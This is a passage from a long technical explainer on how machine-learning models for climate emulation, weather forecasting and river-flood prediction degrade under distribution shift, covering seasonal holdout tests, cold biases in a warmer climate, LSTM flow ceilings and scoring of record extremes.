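ED = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

where E means the average and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two states. The formula compares the differences between the seasons with the ordinary variation inside each.

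Suppose winter days are equally often 0 and 10 °C, and summer days 20 and 30 °C. The four possible winter–summer pairs differ by 20, 30, 10 and 20 degrees, which averages 20. Two random winter days are equally likely to differ by 0 or 10 degrees, which averages 5, and the same is true of two summer days. The energy distance is twice the average difference between the seasons minus the average difference within each, or 2 × 20 − 5 − 5 = 30. For two identical seasons it would be 2 × 5 − 5 − 5 = 0.

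The energy distance also responds to changes in how variables combine, unlike a distance calculated for one variable at a time. Suppose that half the days in one season are warm and humid and the rest are cold and dry, while half the days in another season are warm and dry and the rest are cold and humid. Temperature has the same distribution in both seasons, and so does humidity, so a separate distance for each variable is zero. If each variable is coded as 0 or 1, the energy distance is about 0.59.

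In the ClimSim tests, the correlation between the energy distance and the logarithm of the error ratio was 0.45 to 0.57 in the four regions, so distance accounted for between a fifth and a third of the variation in that logarithm. The correlation was positive for all seven designs, all four training seasons and all three groups of outputs, though it was weak (0.21) for networks trained on autumn. The paper's significance levels are probably too favourable, because the 1,008 results share only 24 distances. The energy distance between two seasons is the same whichever one is used for training, so each of the four regions has only six distances, one for each pair of seasons.

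Two of the exceptions have physical explanations. Networks trained on northern winter predicted radiation better in spring than in autumn, although spring was further from winter in energy distance. The heat radiation that reaches the ground from the sky depends mainly on the air's temperature and humidity, and early spring is still cold and dry. The many other inputs that had changed by spring had little effect on this output. In the second exception, networks trained on autumn predicted some changes in summer cloud better than networks trained on summer did, because autumn's values covered nearly the whole summer range and extended beyond it.

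These tests cover only a single step. In a running climate simulation, the network's output affects its next input, so errors can accumulate.

### Why the traffic result was different

The two studies differ in at least four ways that could explain their opposite findings.

| | Traffic | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of inputs | By the mean and spread of each recent window | By fixed constants from the training data |
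| Distance | Wasserstein-1, on one variable | Energy distance, on all inputs together |
| Measure of harm | Change in the model's own error | Error relative to a model trained on the test season |
| New conditions in the training data | Almost certainly | No |

When a model normalises its inputs with fixed constants, a change in their average level reaches the network in full. If the constants come from winter temperatures with a mean of 0 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, a summer day at 20 °C enters the network as 4, a value that hardly ever occurs in winter. Normalising each input window separately removes most of that change.

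No study varies these four features one at a time. The traffic audit made partial checks, but neither correcting for difficulty nor recalculating the distance on rescaled windows reproduced the climate result.

The withheld seasons are probably the most important difference, since withholding weekends from a graph model nearly doubled its weekend error in the traffic audit. A proper test would train the same network with and without the new season, under both kinds of rescaling, and calculate both distances each time. Per-window normalisation would need adjusting for climate data, because the physics depends on absolute values, such as the 0 °C freezing point of water, and not only on departures from the past week's average.

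### Seasons as a stand-in for a warmer climate

Withholding a season requires no new data. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether doing so also indicates how well a model will perform as the climate warms. They used ERA5 and 200 small networks with randomly chosen sizes and training settings. Each network estimated a month's precipitation at a grid point from that month's air temperature near the ground, the total water vapour overhead, and the height at which the pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, which rises as the air below warms.

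Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested each of the 200 designs in two ways. For the seasonal test, they trained it on the cool season of every year from 1979 to 2025 and tested it on the warm season. For the climate test, they trained it on all months from 1979 to 1988 and tested it on all months from 2019 to 2025. In three of the four regions, designs with lower errors in the seasonal test also tended to have lower errors in the climate test. The researchers attribute the exception to a weak climate signal, since the designs' ranking is mostly noise where four decades of warming hardly affect how their errors compare. An appendix reports the seasonal test in both directions, but its text and figure captions are inconsistent about which results belong to which direction.

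This is a reason to withhold a season when choosing between designs. The experiment compares only the order of the designs, so it does not estimate how large the error will be in a warmer climate. The two tests also share the warm seasons of 2019 to 2025, which make up a quarter of the climate test. Some of the agreement may come from this overlap, or from some designs being better at estimating precipitation under any conditions. The experiment also covers only one simple task with monthly data, so it is weak evidence about a full weather model.

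### Forecasts started in 1955, 2023 and 2049

An earlier study, *Robustness of AI-Based Weather Forecasts in a Changing Climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024), tested three full weather models in a different climate: AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), GraphCast from Google DeepMind, and Pangu-Weather from Huawei. All three were trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 or 2018, and AIFS and GraphCast had some further training on ECMWF data up to 2020 and 2021.

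The researchers started a ten-day forecast on every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. They used 1955, which was about 1.4°C colder than 2023, to represent the pre-industrial climate. The 2049 weather came from a physics-based climate simulation in which the world was about 1.5°C warmer than in 2023 and 2.9°C warmer than before industrialisation.

All three models gave useful forecasts in all three years. Their RMSE for air temperature two metres above the ground was about the same in 2049 as in 2023, and somewhat higher in 1955. Rackow and colleagues conclude that the processes that shape the weather over a few days may not differ fundamentally in a warmer climate. This fits the view that the change is largely an input shift.

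The bias was less reassuring. The table shows the approximate drift in global mean temperature over ten days, relative to the reference data for each year.

| Model | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.3 K | Close to zero | −0.4 K |
| GraphCast | +0.3 K | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3 K | −0.3 K | −0.7 K |

AIFS drifted towards the climate of its training data, warming in the cold year and cooling in the warm one. Pangu-Weather cooled in every year, but its drift in 2049 was the same as that of AIFS once its usual 0.3 K of cooling is subtracted. In 2049, GraphCast became too cold over land and too warm over the tropical oceans, and these errors offset each other in the average.

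Missing inputs account for part of the drift. None of the three models receives sea ice extent as an input. In the 2049 simulation, much of the ice in the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, was gone, and all three models forecast temperatures there that were far too low. For these models this is a relation shift, because the same state of the air now occurs above open water instead of ice. It would be an input shift for a model that also received ice cover.

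Since no observations from 2049 exist, the result depends on the simulation. The simulation uses a version of ECMWF's physics-based model, and AIFS and GraphCast had both trained on data from that model, which may have improved their scores. Rackow and colleagues suggest this is why AIFS had a lower error in 2049 than in 2023 for the first two days. To check whether the change of data source had caused the cold bias, they also started forecasts from the simulation's versions of 2020 and 2025. The strong cold bias appeared only in the 2049 forecasts.

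Drift of this kind is common but not universal. In a conference abstract, *Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models*, Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack (2026) applied the earlier test's design to a partly different set of models. GraphCast's forecasts again cooled towards its training climate, mostly over northern land and most strongly in the northern summer. GenCast, which generates a range of possible forecasts, instead became too warm over the southern oceans, and by the tenth day of the 2049 forecasts it had lost nearly all its skill near the poles. The most stable models were AIFS and NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with physical equations. AIFS was one of the two models with a cold bias in the earlier test, so the size of the drift seems to depend on details of the model and the measurement.

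### The pull towards the training period's average

Forecasts of recent weather already show cold biases. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, compared forecasts of land temperature with ERA5 for the five northern winters from December 2020 to February 2025. FourCastNet's forecasts were on average 0.35 K too cold two days ahead and 0.45 K too cold nine days ahead. Pangu-Weather's were 0.26 K and 0.07 K too cold at the same lead times. The forecast temperatures resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier, or 20 to 25 years earlier in the eastern United States. The training data for both models centre on the late 1990s.

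A persistence forecast, which repeats the temperature from nine days before, had almost no bias, because about 90% of the days it draws on also fall in the period being forecast. This doesn't make persistence a good guide to any particular day.

The weather models' errors also depended on how warm it was. The hottest tenth of FourCastNet's nine-day forecasts were 0.91 K too cold, while the coldest tenth had almost no bias. For Pangu-Weather, the hottest tenth were 0.34 K too cold and the coldest tenth 0.12 K too warm. Landsberg and Barnes point out that the training data contain two to three times as many equally extreme examples for today's coldest tenth of temperatures as for the hottest tenth.

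A simple calculation shows how a pull towards the average can arise. As Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, a review, the forecast that minimises squared error is the average of all the outcomes that could follow from the inputs. If the inputs are noisy or incomplete, this average lies closer to the training mean than the true temperature does. Write m for the training mean, T for the true temperature and k for a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when the inputs are less informative. On average,

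forecast = m + k(T − m)

bias = forecast − T = −(1 − k)(T − m)

If k = 0.8, the forecast is 0.4 K too cold when the true temperature is 2 K above the training mean, 1 K too cold at 5 K above, and 0.6 K too warm at 3 K below. If the climate warms, more days fall above the old mean, so forecasts become too cold on average, with the largest errors on the hottest days. Real weather models are far more complicated, but FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather showed the same pattern.

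Subtracting the average bias only partly corrects the forecasts. Adding 0.45 K to all of FourCastNet's nine-day forecasts would bring their average bias to zero, but the hottest tenth would still be about 0.46 K too cold, and the coldest tenth would then be about 0.45 K too warm.

Some of the bias in these forecasts may not come from old training data. Landsberg and Barnes used forecasts that started from the US weather agency's estimate of current conditions, but both models had trained on ERA5. A difference between the two sources could produce a bias by itself. Pangu-Weather's bias was also smaller after nine days than after two, whereas a steady drift towards an older climate would make the bias grow.

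The third model in the study is stronger evidence for the pull. ACE2 is an AI climate model that simulates decades at a time and takes the carbon dioxide level as an input. Its developers withheld 1996 to 2010 from training, and the land temperatures it simulated for those winters were 0.35 K too cold, again similar to temperatures 15 to 20 years earlier. The training data included most years from 2011 to 2022, so a lack of warm years can't be the whole explanation. The data also went back to 1940, which made their average year about 1975.

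ACE2's errors had a different pattern from those of the weather models. They were larger for the coldest temperatures than for the hottest, and larger in winter than in summer. Winters have warmed faster than summers since the middle of the twentieth century, and over much of the Northern Hemisphere the coldest winter days have warmed fastest. ACE2 was therefore most biased where the climate had moved furthest from the training average. Other models have a similar weakness. Beucler and colleagues describe the first results of AIMIP, a project that compares AI models' simulations of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024. Several models reproduced the main features of the period, but some underestimated its warming trend. The models' responses also differed when the researchers warmed the sea surface uniformly.

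### Accuracy and stability in climate emulators

Some climate emulators take in levels of greenhouse gases and air pollutants and return maps of monthly temperature and precipitation, imitating a physics-based climate model without simulating weather. Developers often train them on simulations of several possible futures, so a test on another simulated future may contain little that is new. Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, avoided this by training only on simulations of 1850 to 2014.

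The researchers compared three networks. U-Net and ConvLSTM use convolutions, which combine each point on the map with its neighbours. ClimaX is a larger network, pretrained on many climate simulations, that can relate distant parts of the map directly. They tested all three on 2015 to 2023 and on two scenarios that run to 2100, one with deep cuts in emissions and one with heavy use of fossil fuels. The table gives the change in error relative to the error on a random tenth of the months from 1850 to 2014, which they had kept out of training. The figures are for imitating the climate model EC-Earth3. For a second climate model, the changes had the same signs but were smaller.

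| Test | Quantity | U-Net | ConvLSTM | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2023 | Temperature | −2.9% | −3.6% | +4.8% |
| 2015–2023 | Precipitation | +2.3% | +1.9% | +5.2% |
| Low emissions | Temperature | −3.6% | −4.2% | +4.6% |
| Low emissions | Precipitation | +4.2% | +3.8% | +4.8% |
| High emissions | Temperature | −3.9% | −4.6% | +8.2% |
| High emissions | Precipitation | +7.2% | +6.7% | +8.4% |

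Navarro and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and stability, because ClimaX had the lowest error in every test but its error also increased the most. ClimaX was still the best choice of the three, even in the high-emission scenario.

The result is also weak evidence about good emulators. All three networks had errors of about 0.8 to 1.1, even on the held-out historical months. Navarro and colleagues give 0.2 to 0.3 as typical of the best emulators. A network that has learned little from its inputs has little accuracy to lose when those inputs change, so some of the stability may reflect a poor fit. ClimaX's pretraining also included historical simulations from the same archive, which may have lowered its errors.

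An earlier test by the same group shows how much the percentages depend on the set-up. Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, trained the networks on future scenarios, withholding a different one each time. U-Net's temperature error rose by as much as 69%, and ClimaX's by as much as 135%. ConvLSTM's errors never changed by more than 6%. ClimaX's error for 2015 to 2023 fell in this study but rose in the later one. ConvLSTM was fairly stable in both studies, but the percentages for the other two networks differed between them.

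The 2026 paper also describes climate change as a shift in both the inputs and the relation between inputs and outputs, whereas Stanley-Clamp and colleagues treat it as a shift in the inputs alone. They differ mostly because they consider models with different inputs. A ClimSim network receives a detailed description of the air in a column. An emulator that receives only the current month's gases and pollutants isn't given the heat the ocean has already absorbed, so the same inputs can go with different temperatures.

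### Splitting a network by physical regime

A model built around the physics should be more stable if the physics stays the same while the mix of conditions changes. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested this in the northern mid-latitudes on two ClimSim outputs, the sunlight the ground absorbs and the heat radiation it receives from the sky. They reduced the inputs to 12, including humidity, cloud water and the angle of the sun.

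Their physical model has 38 adjustable parameters. It calculates radiation once for a clear sky and once for a cloudy sky, then mixes the two results according to an estimate of cloudiness. For sunlight, each calculation has the form

absorbed sunlight = incoming sunlight × (cosine of the sun's angle from vertical)^γ × fraction transmitted × (1 − fraction reflected)

where γ is one of the parameters. The heat calculation uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law, under which radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. A surface at 30 °C (303 K) therefore emits (303 / 273)⁴ ≈ 1.52 times as much as the same surface at 0 °C. A model that contains this law can reproduce the difference without any summer data.

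They compared it with two ordinary networks of about 8 million parameters each and with a network split by regime. The split network has four parts, one for each combination of clear or cloudy sky and sunlight or heat. Each part receives only the inputs that matter for its task, and the physical model's cloudiness estimate sets the weights for mixing the parts' outputs. Clear and cloudy skies occur in every season, so a change of season mainly alters how often each part is needed.

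The physical model was the least accurate in the season it had trained on, but its error ratio rose least as the test season moved away from that season. The ordinary networks were accurate in their training season but deteriorated fastest outside it. The split network came between them on both measures, whichever of the four seasons the models trained on. It differs from the ordinary networks in having separate parts, fewer inputs for each part and only about 2 million parameters, and the experiment doesn't show which of these helped most. Designing a split network also requires knowing the relevant regimes in advance, which is easy for clouds and radiation but may be hard for other processes.

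A model with a higher error ratio can still be the more accurate one. Suppose an ordinary network's error rises from 4 to 6 in a new season and the physical model's rises from 10 to 10.5. If the new season is no harder than the old one, the ratios are about 1.5 and 1.05, but the network's error is still much lower. In the radiation tests, the simpler of the two ordinary networks likewise remained more accurate than the more robust models in every season. The physical model would become the better choice only if a shift were large enough to raise the network's error above the physical model's, and no season in the data was that different.

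## River forecasts for unmeasured rivers and larger floods

River forecasters can face larger changes than a missing season. Many rivers have no flow gauge, so there are no records to train on. Even on a river with records, the next flood may be larger than any recorded there.

A river's catchment is the land that drains into it above a given point. Hydrologists often divide the flow at that point by the catchment's area. This gives a depth of water in millimetres (mm) a day, which they can compare with rainfall. A flow of 10 mm a day from 100 square kilometres is a million cubic metres a day, or about 12 cubic metres a second.

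### How an LSTM turns rainfall into flow

A river's flow can depend on weather from months earlier because snow, soil and rock store water. Many river models therefore use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a series one day at a time and carries a set of numbers forward as a memory. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained a typical LSTM on catchments in Switzerland. Each forecast uses 365 days of data on precipitation, minimum and maximum temperature, sunshine and snow.

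The network has 64 units. Each unit holds one remembered number, its cell state c, and updates it on every day t:

c_t = f_t × c_{t−1} + i_t × g_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

The forget gate f is the fraction of the old state that the unit keeps. The input gate i controls how much of the new signal g enters the state, and the output gate o controls how much of the state the unit outputs as h. All three gates lie between 0 and 1, and g lies between −1 and 1. The network recalculates the gates and g every day from that day's inputs and the previous day's outputs, using weights that stay fixed after training. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. To get the flow, the network multiplies each unit's output by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total to mm a day.

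Suppose one unit has come to track snow, and its state is 2 at the end of winter. If f is 0.8 on each warm day and nothing new enters, the state falls to 1.6 after one day, 1.28 after two and about 1.02 after three, much as a melting snowpack shrinks. Nobody programs the unit to track snow, and its state isn't measured on a physical scale such as millimetres.

Along with the weather, the network receives fixed features of the catchment. Baste and colleagues used 22, including area, slope, soil type, forest cover and the share of precipitation that falls as snow. The network can't learn from these features if it is trained on a single river, because they never vary. When it is trained on hundreds of catchments, its gates can learn to depend on them, for example by releasing water faster where slopes are steep. The model can then forecast an unmeasured river using only the river's weather and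 its catchment features, which come from maps and surveys.

For a model that receives only weather data, moving to another river is a relation shift, because the same storm produces different flows in different catchments. Adding the features turns much of this into an input shift, but it doesn't help with anything they leave out, such as when a dam operator decides to release water.

### Tests on rivers withheld from training

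Hydrologists usually score flow forecasts with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences between the flow and its mean)

This is skill calculated from squared errors, with the river's own average flow as the baseline.

In an influential test, *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins* (2019), Kratzert and colleagues divided 531 US catchments into groups and forecast each group with an LSTM trained only on the others. The LSTM had a median NSE of 0.69. The Sacramento model, a conceptual model that treats a catchment as a few connected stores of water, had a median of 0.64, even though the researchers had calibrated it on each river's own records. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues cite this result in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022) as evidence against the common view that physical understanding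 makes a model more reliable outside its training data.

Nearing and colleagues tested a flood forecasting model worldwide in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (2024). According to Scimex's summary of the study, *AI could help predict floods where traditional methods struggle*, they trained the model on 5,680 gauges and compared it with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), the leading global system. On rivers without gauges, the model's forecasts five days ahead were at least as reliable as GloFAS's forecasts for the same day. The model was also at least as accurate for five-year floods, which have a 20% chance of occurring in any year, as GloFAS was for one-year floods. However, Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues note in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation beyond the limits of traditional and data-driven models* (2026) that the test allowed timing errors of up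 to two days, whereas the most damaging floods can develop within hours of a storm.

Google's public flood service, Flood Hub, now runs a second version of this model. *The Next-Generation Google Flood Forecasting Model & Community Resources* (Loike, Nearing and Cohen, 2026) describes training it on nearly 16,000 gauges, about three times as many as before. It uses both AI and conventional weather forecasts, and if a weather source fails, it averages over the sources that remain. Its seven-day forecasts are about as accurate as the old model's five-day forecasts.

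*The next chapter in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen, 2026) reports that the new version extends the reliable forecast range, measured from the old version's same-day forecast, by six days on gauged rivers but only one day on ungauged ones. Google made most of these comparisons itself. The Czech Hydrometeorological Institute, which tested the system as Google's partner, found the system's forecasts about as good as those of locally calibrated conceptual models.

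Google now forecasts floods in 150 countries where more than 2 billion people live, according to Hunt (2026) in *Ask a Scientist*, but it can't check the forecasts everywhere. When Google expanded the service in 2024, Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* identified a lack of validation data as the limit on further expansion. Google also released forecasts for the unvalidated locations, but in a separate layer intended for researchers and experts.

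A good score for daily flow also doesn't guarantee good flood warnings. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) reports tests of a different model, which was trained on each half of a set of 892 gauging stations and tested on the other half. The median R², a score that works like the NSE, was 0.58, but the mean was only 0.32 because the model did very badly at some stations. For detecting floods, the average F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, was 0.185 out of 1. That corresponds to almost nine misses or false alarms for every flood correctly forecast, although the paper describes this as detecting floods well.

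### Why an LSTM has a highest possible forecast

However much it rains, a standard LSTM can't forecast a flow above a certain level. A unit's output is h = o × tanh(c). Since o is between 0 and 1 and tanh(c) is between −1 and 1, h is always between −1 and 1. With output weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the network's total is

y = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Each term wₖhₖ is largest when hₖ has the same sign as its weight and is as far from zero as possible, and it can never exceed the absolute value |wₖ|. Therefore

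y < b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

Developers usually train on flows rescaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the last step multiplies y by the standard deviation of the training flows and adds their mean.

For example, a network might have three units with weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2, and a constant of 0.1, where the mean flow is 2 mm a day and the standard deviation is 5 mm a day. As the units' outputs approach 1, −1 and 1, the total approaches its maximum of 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 1.2 = 2.6. The forecast therefore cannot exceed 2 + 5 × 2.6 = 15 mm a day, however large the storm. This limit is the same for every catchment the network covers.

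The limit can be even lower after a single day of rain. Because i is less than 1 and g lies between −1 and 1, one day adds less than 1 to a cell state, however much rain falls. If all three states start at zero, each output stays between −0.76 and 0.76, because tanh(1) is about 0.76. The highest flow the model can predict for that day is 2 + 5 × (0.1 + 0.76 × 2.5), or about 12 mm. After three days the states can approach 3, and since tanh(3) is 0.995, the limit rises to almost the full 15 mm.

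Training can raise the ceiling on predicted flow by increasing the output weights, so the network's design does not force the ceiling below the largest flow in the training data. The ceiling may still end up below that flow, depending on what the network learns.

### Synthetic storms in Switzerland

Baste and colleagues calculated that the ceiling for their Swiss model, an ensemble of five LSTMs, averaged 73 mm a day. The largest flow in the training data was 183 mm a day, during a flood on the Chli Schliere stream in August 2005. Flow exceeded 73 mm on 66 days in the training data, so the model could not reproduce even some of the floods it had trained on.

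To test how the LSTM responds to extreme rain, the researchers chose 201 very wet days at 25 catchments in the test period. They replaced the recorded rain with estimates of the heaviest one-, three- and five-day rainfall expected once in 50, 100 and 300 years, and left the other inputs unchanged. The LSTM's highest flow forecast was 60 mm a day, for a storm of 304 mm in one day. Even 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days didn't raise the forecast above 60 mm a day.

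They compared it with a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of HBV, a conceptual model that moves water between stores. A simple store releases a fixed fraction of its contents each day. If the fraction is 0.3, a store holding 100 mm releases 30 mm and one holding 200 mm releases 60 mm. In this hybrid, the LSTM's limits apply to the parameters but not to the flow. The table shows how much rain and forecast flow increased from the 50-year to the 300-year one-day storm.

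| Storms | Rain | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three with the highest flows | +39% | +6% | +51% |
| The one with the highest flow in each of the 25 catchments | +43% | +25% | +48% |

Hydrologists generally expect a larger share of the rain to run off in a bigger storm, because more of the ground is already saturated. In the LSTM's forecasts for these storms, that share fell as the rain increased, while the hybrid's flow rose roughly in line with the rain. Its highest forecast was 144 mm a day, still below the largest training flow. Because the storms were invented, there are no measured flows to check the forecasts against, so the experiment shows that the hybrid is more plausible but not that its forecasts are accurate. The LSTM was slightly better on the real weather of the test period, with a median NSE of 0.84 against the hybrid's 0.79. It also had the lower error on the 201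 wet days with their recorded rain.

Baste and colleagues couldn't determine why training produced such a low ceiling. The 66 days make up about 0.01% of the training data, so fitting them may not be worth a loss of accuracy on ordinary days. Rainfall and flow measurements are also noisy, which pulls forecasts towards the average, as with the temperature forecasts in the previous section.

The gates, as well as the ceiling, limited the model's output. In one-day storms, they admitted so little of the extra rain that many units stayed well short of their maximum output. Gates level off too, so once an input gate is close to 1, more rain can hardly open it further.

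### Withheld floods in the United States

Frame and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. Using 498 US catchments, they trained only on years with no flood larger than a five-year flood and tested on years with larger ones, so every test year contained a flow above anything in that catchment's training data. They tested a standard LSTM, the Sacramento model, the physics-based US National Water Model, and a mass-conserving LSTM, which has to account for all the water that enters it. The table gives medians across the catchments.

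| Model | NSE | Bias in the highest 2% of flows |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.81 | −17% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.77 | −24% |
| Sacramento | 0.66 | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.67 | −20% |

All four models underestimated high flows, but the standard LSTM was closest. On annual peaks alone, the National Water Model did slightly better than the LSTM for floods with return periods of 25 to 100 years. It had an advantage because its developers had calibrated it on a period that included large floods. The evidence on the rarest floods is limited, since only 84 of the test years had a flood beyond the 100-year level.

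The two studies are compatible, partly because they use different definitions of a flood larger than those in training. Frame and colleagues left each catchment's largest floods out of training, but they trained one network on all the catchments together. A flow that is extreme in a dry catchment may be ordinary in a wet one, so the network had probably trained on flows of that size elsewhere. A ceiling of 73 mm a day also makes no difference on a river whose 100-year flood is 30 mm a day. Baste and colleagues pushed the model's predictions towards the ceiling, and the problem was worst in the catchments with the highest flows.

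The studies also addressed different questions. Frame and colleagues compared models on real floods, where the conceptual and physics-based models also had large errors. An LSTM can be the most accurate of the four and still have an upper limit on the flow it can forecast. Weather models appear to have a similar limit on record heat, although the mechanism may be different.

Later tests with the same withheld floods were less favourable to the LSTM. According to Baste and colleagues, *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025) reports that a hybrid model was slightly better than an LSTM at the most extreme events. In that study, the LSTM's forecasts lacked the long tail of very high flows that the other models produced.

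### Attempts to remove the ceiling

Baste and colleagues tried several changes to their LSTM, and the table gives the results in mm a day. The highest forecasts in the last two rows come only from the three most responsive storms.

| Version | Ceiling | Highest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 64 units | 73 | 60 |
| 256 units | 120 | 76 |
| 64 units, with US catchments added | 115 | 84 |
| 256 units, with US catchments added | 193 | 110 |
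| Extra penalty on the largest error | 101–110 | 63 |
| Exponential gates | 66 | 52 |

More units and more varied data helped most, but the forecasts rose much less than the ceiling did. Adding the US catchments also raised the largest flow in the training data to 299 mm a day, so the best version's highest forecast was still far below it. The extra penalty reduced the median NSE from 0.84 to 0.75 and hardly changed the highest forecast. The researchers also replaced the final tanh with a function that has no upper limit, but training became unstable, which the limits on an LSTM's internal values are partly meant to prevent.

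Removing the ceiling doesn't by itself make flood forecasts accurate. The mass-conserving LSTM that Frame and colleagues tested has no such ceiling, because its units store amounts of water without passing them through tanh. Yet it underestimated high flows more than the standard LSTM did. This may be because it can't create water to make up for rain that the measurements missed. Baste and colleagues suspected a related problem in four Swiss catchments, where their hybrid model got the timing right but drifted further and further from the measured flow.

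The best recent evidence for hybrids comes from Yang and colleagues, who built an hourly model of more than 800,000 US river reaches. It combines HBV with a calculation of how floods travel downstream and a separate component for rain that falls too fast for the soil to absorb. On a standard set of US catchments, an hourly LSTM had a slightly higher median NSE than the hybrid, 0.726 against 0.710. But in floods beyond the 100-year level, the LSTM's typical error in peak flow was 59%, while the hybrid's was nearly 40%, which is still large for deciding the height of a flood wall. Some of the difference may come from the rainfall data, since the two models used different sources.

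A physical structure doesn't guarantee a physically sensible response either. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models with pairs of artificial weather records that differ in one respect. For example, warmer air with the same rain should reduce the flow. A pretrained flood-forecasting LSTM failed 6 of the 11 tests that applied to it, but the 22 process-based models in the study passed only 76% of theirs, against 74% for the AI models. The usual scores can miss such faults. In a separate experiment, a fitted conceptual model that lost 15% of its water to an unreported leak still had an NSE of 0.93.

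## Weather forecasts of record heat, cold and wind

AI weather models tend to forecast too low a temperature on record-hot days, much as the LSTM underestimated the largest floods. The evidence that they cannot forecast above some maximum temperature is weaker, because part of it comes from how researchers choose which cases to score.

### How the two kinds of model make a forecast

A physics-based forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere that combines new observations with a recent forecast. The model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses its equations to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, has cells about 9 km wide on 137 vertical levels and runs ten days ahead.

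An AI weather model also starts from an analysis, but it uses a neural network instead of the equations. In training, the network receives the ERA5 state of the atmosphere at one moment and learns to forecast the state a few hours later, usually by minimising the squared error. In use, each forecast becomes the input for the next step. GraphCast moves ahead six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. FuXi, from a team in Shanghai, switches to a different network after day five and again after day ten.

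An AI forecast takes minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based one needs a supercomputer, as Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. But AI models still depend on physics-based ones, which help produce ERA5 and the analyses that most AI forecasts start from.

### The records of 2020

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the physics-based model HRES with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The researchers took the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month in each land grid cell outside Antarctica. They counted any 2020 reading beyond those values as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind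 records.

Records of this kind are often set somewhere in the world. In an unchanging climate, the hottest reading for a given month is equally likely to fall in any of 40 years, so the latest year has a one-in-40 chance of setting a record. Across 244,450 land cells and 12 months, that would produce about 73,000 monthly heat records a year without any warming. Zhang and colleagues also counted every reading above the old record, at two times of day, so a three-day heatwave could add six records in each cell it covered. Heat records are still rare at any one place and time, and made up about one in 1,100 of the year's readings.

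Across all the data, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models had a lower RMSE for wind. But on records alone, HRES had the lowest error for heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times, and its advantage was largest at lead times of a few days or less. Zhang and colleagues found the same with data from 2018, in different seasons and climate zones, and when they kept only the largest record in each cell and month. GraphCast did worse than HRES on records even though the version they used for 2020 had been trained on data up to 2019, which may have included some of the values counted as unprecedented.

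The AI models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the reading broke the old record. Nearly all their misses were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. A cap on their forecasts would produce this pattern, since a model that never forecasts above an old record of 40 °C misses a 41 °C day by at least 1 degree and a 44 °C day by at least 4. HRES slightly underestimated heat and wind records as the margin grew, and its error on cold records hardly changed.

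The AI models also forecast fewer records than occurred, whereas HRES forecast about the right number. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says the AI models behave as if they had "an implicit ceiling". Baste and colleagues derived such a limit from the LSTM's equations, but nobody has done so for the AI weather models.

### The forecaster's dilemma

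Scoring only the days when a record fell can favour a bad forecaster. Suppose the old record is 40 °C and ten days look alike in advance. Eight of them reach 36 °C, one reaches 41 °C and one reaches 43 °C. One forecaster predicts the average, 37.2 °C, every day. Another predicts 42 °C every day. The second forecaster is closer on both record days, even though its average error over all ten days is 5 °C, compared with 1.9 °C for the first.

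| RMSE | Always 37.2 °C | Always 42 °C |
|---|---|---|
| All ten days | 2.4 °C | 5.4 °C |
| The two record days | 4.9 °C | 1.0 °C |

The second forecaster raises eight false alarms, but they don't count toward the score for record days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasters only on the extremes that happen, forecasters benefit from predicting extremes all the time.

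In the same example, a network trained on squared error would forecast the average, 37.2 °C, every day because of the pull towards the average described earlier, and would never forecast a record. Its error would be −3.8 °C on the 41 °C day and −5.8 °C on the 43 °C day. The error would grow by one degree for each degree above the record, even with no cap on the network's forecasts.

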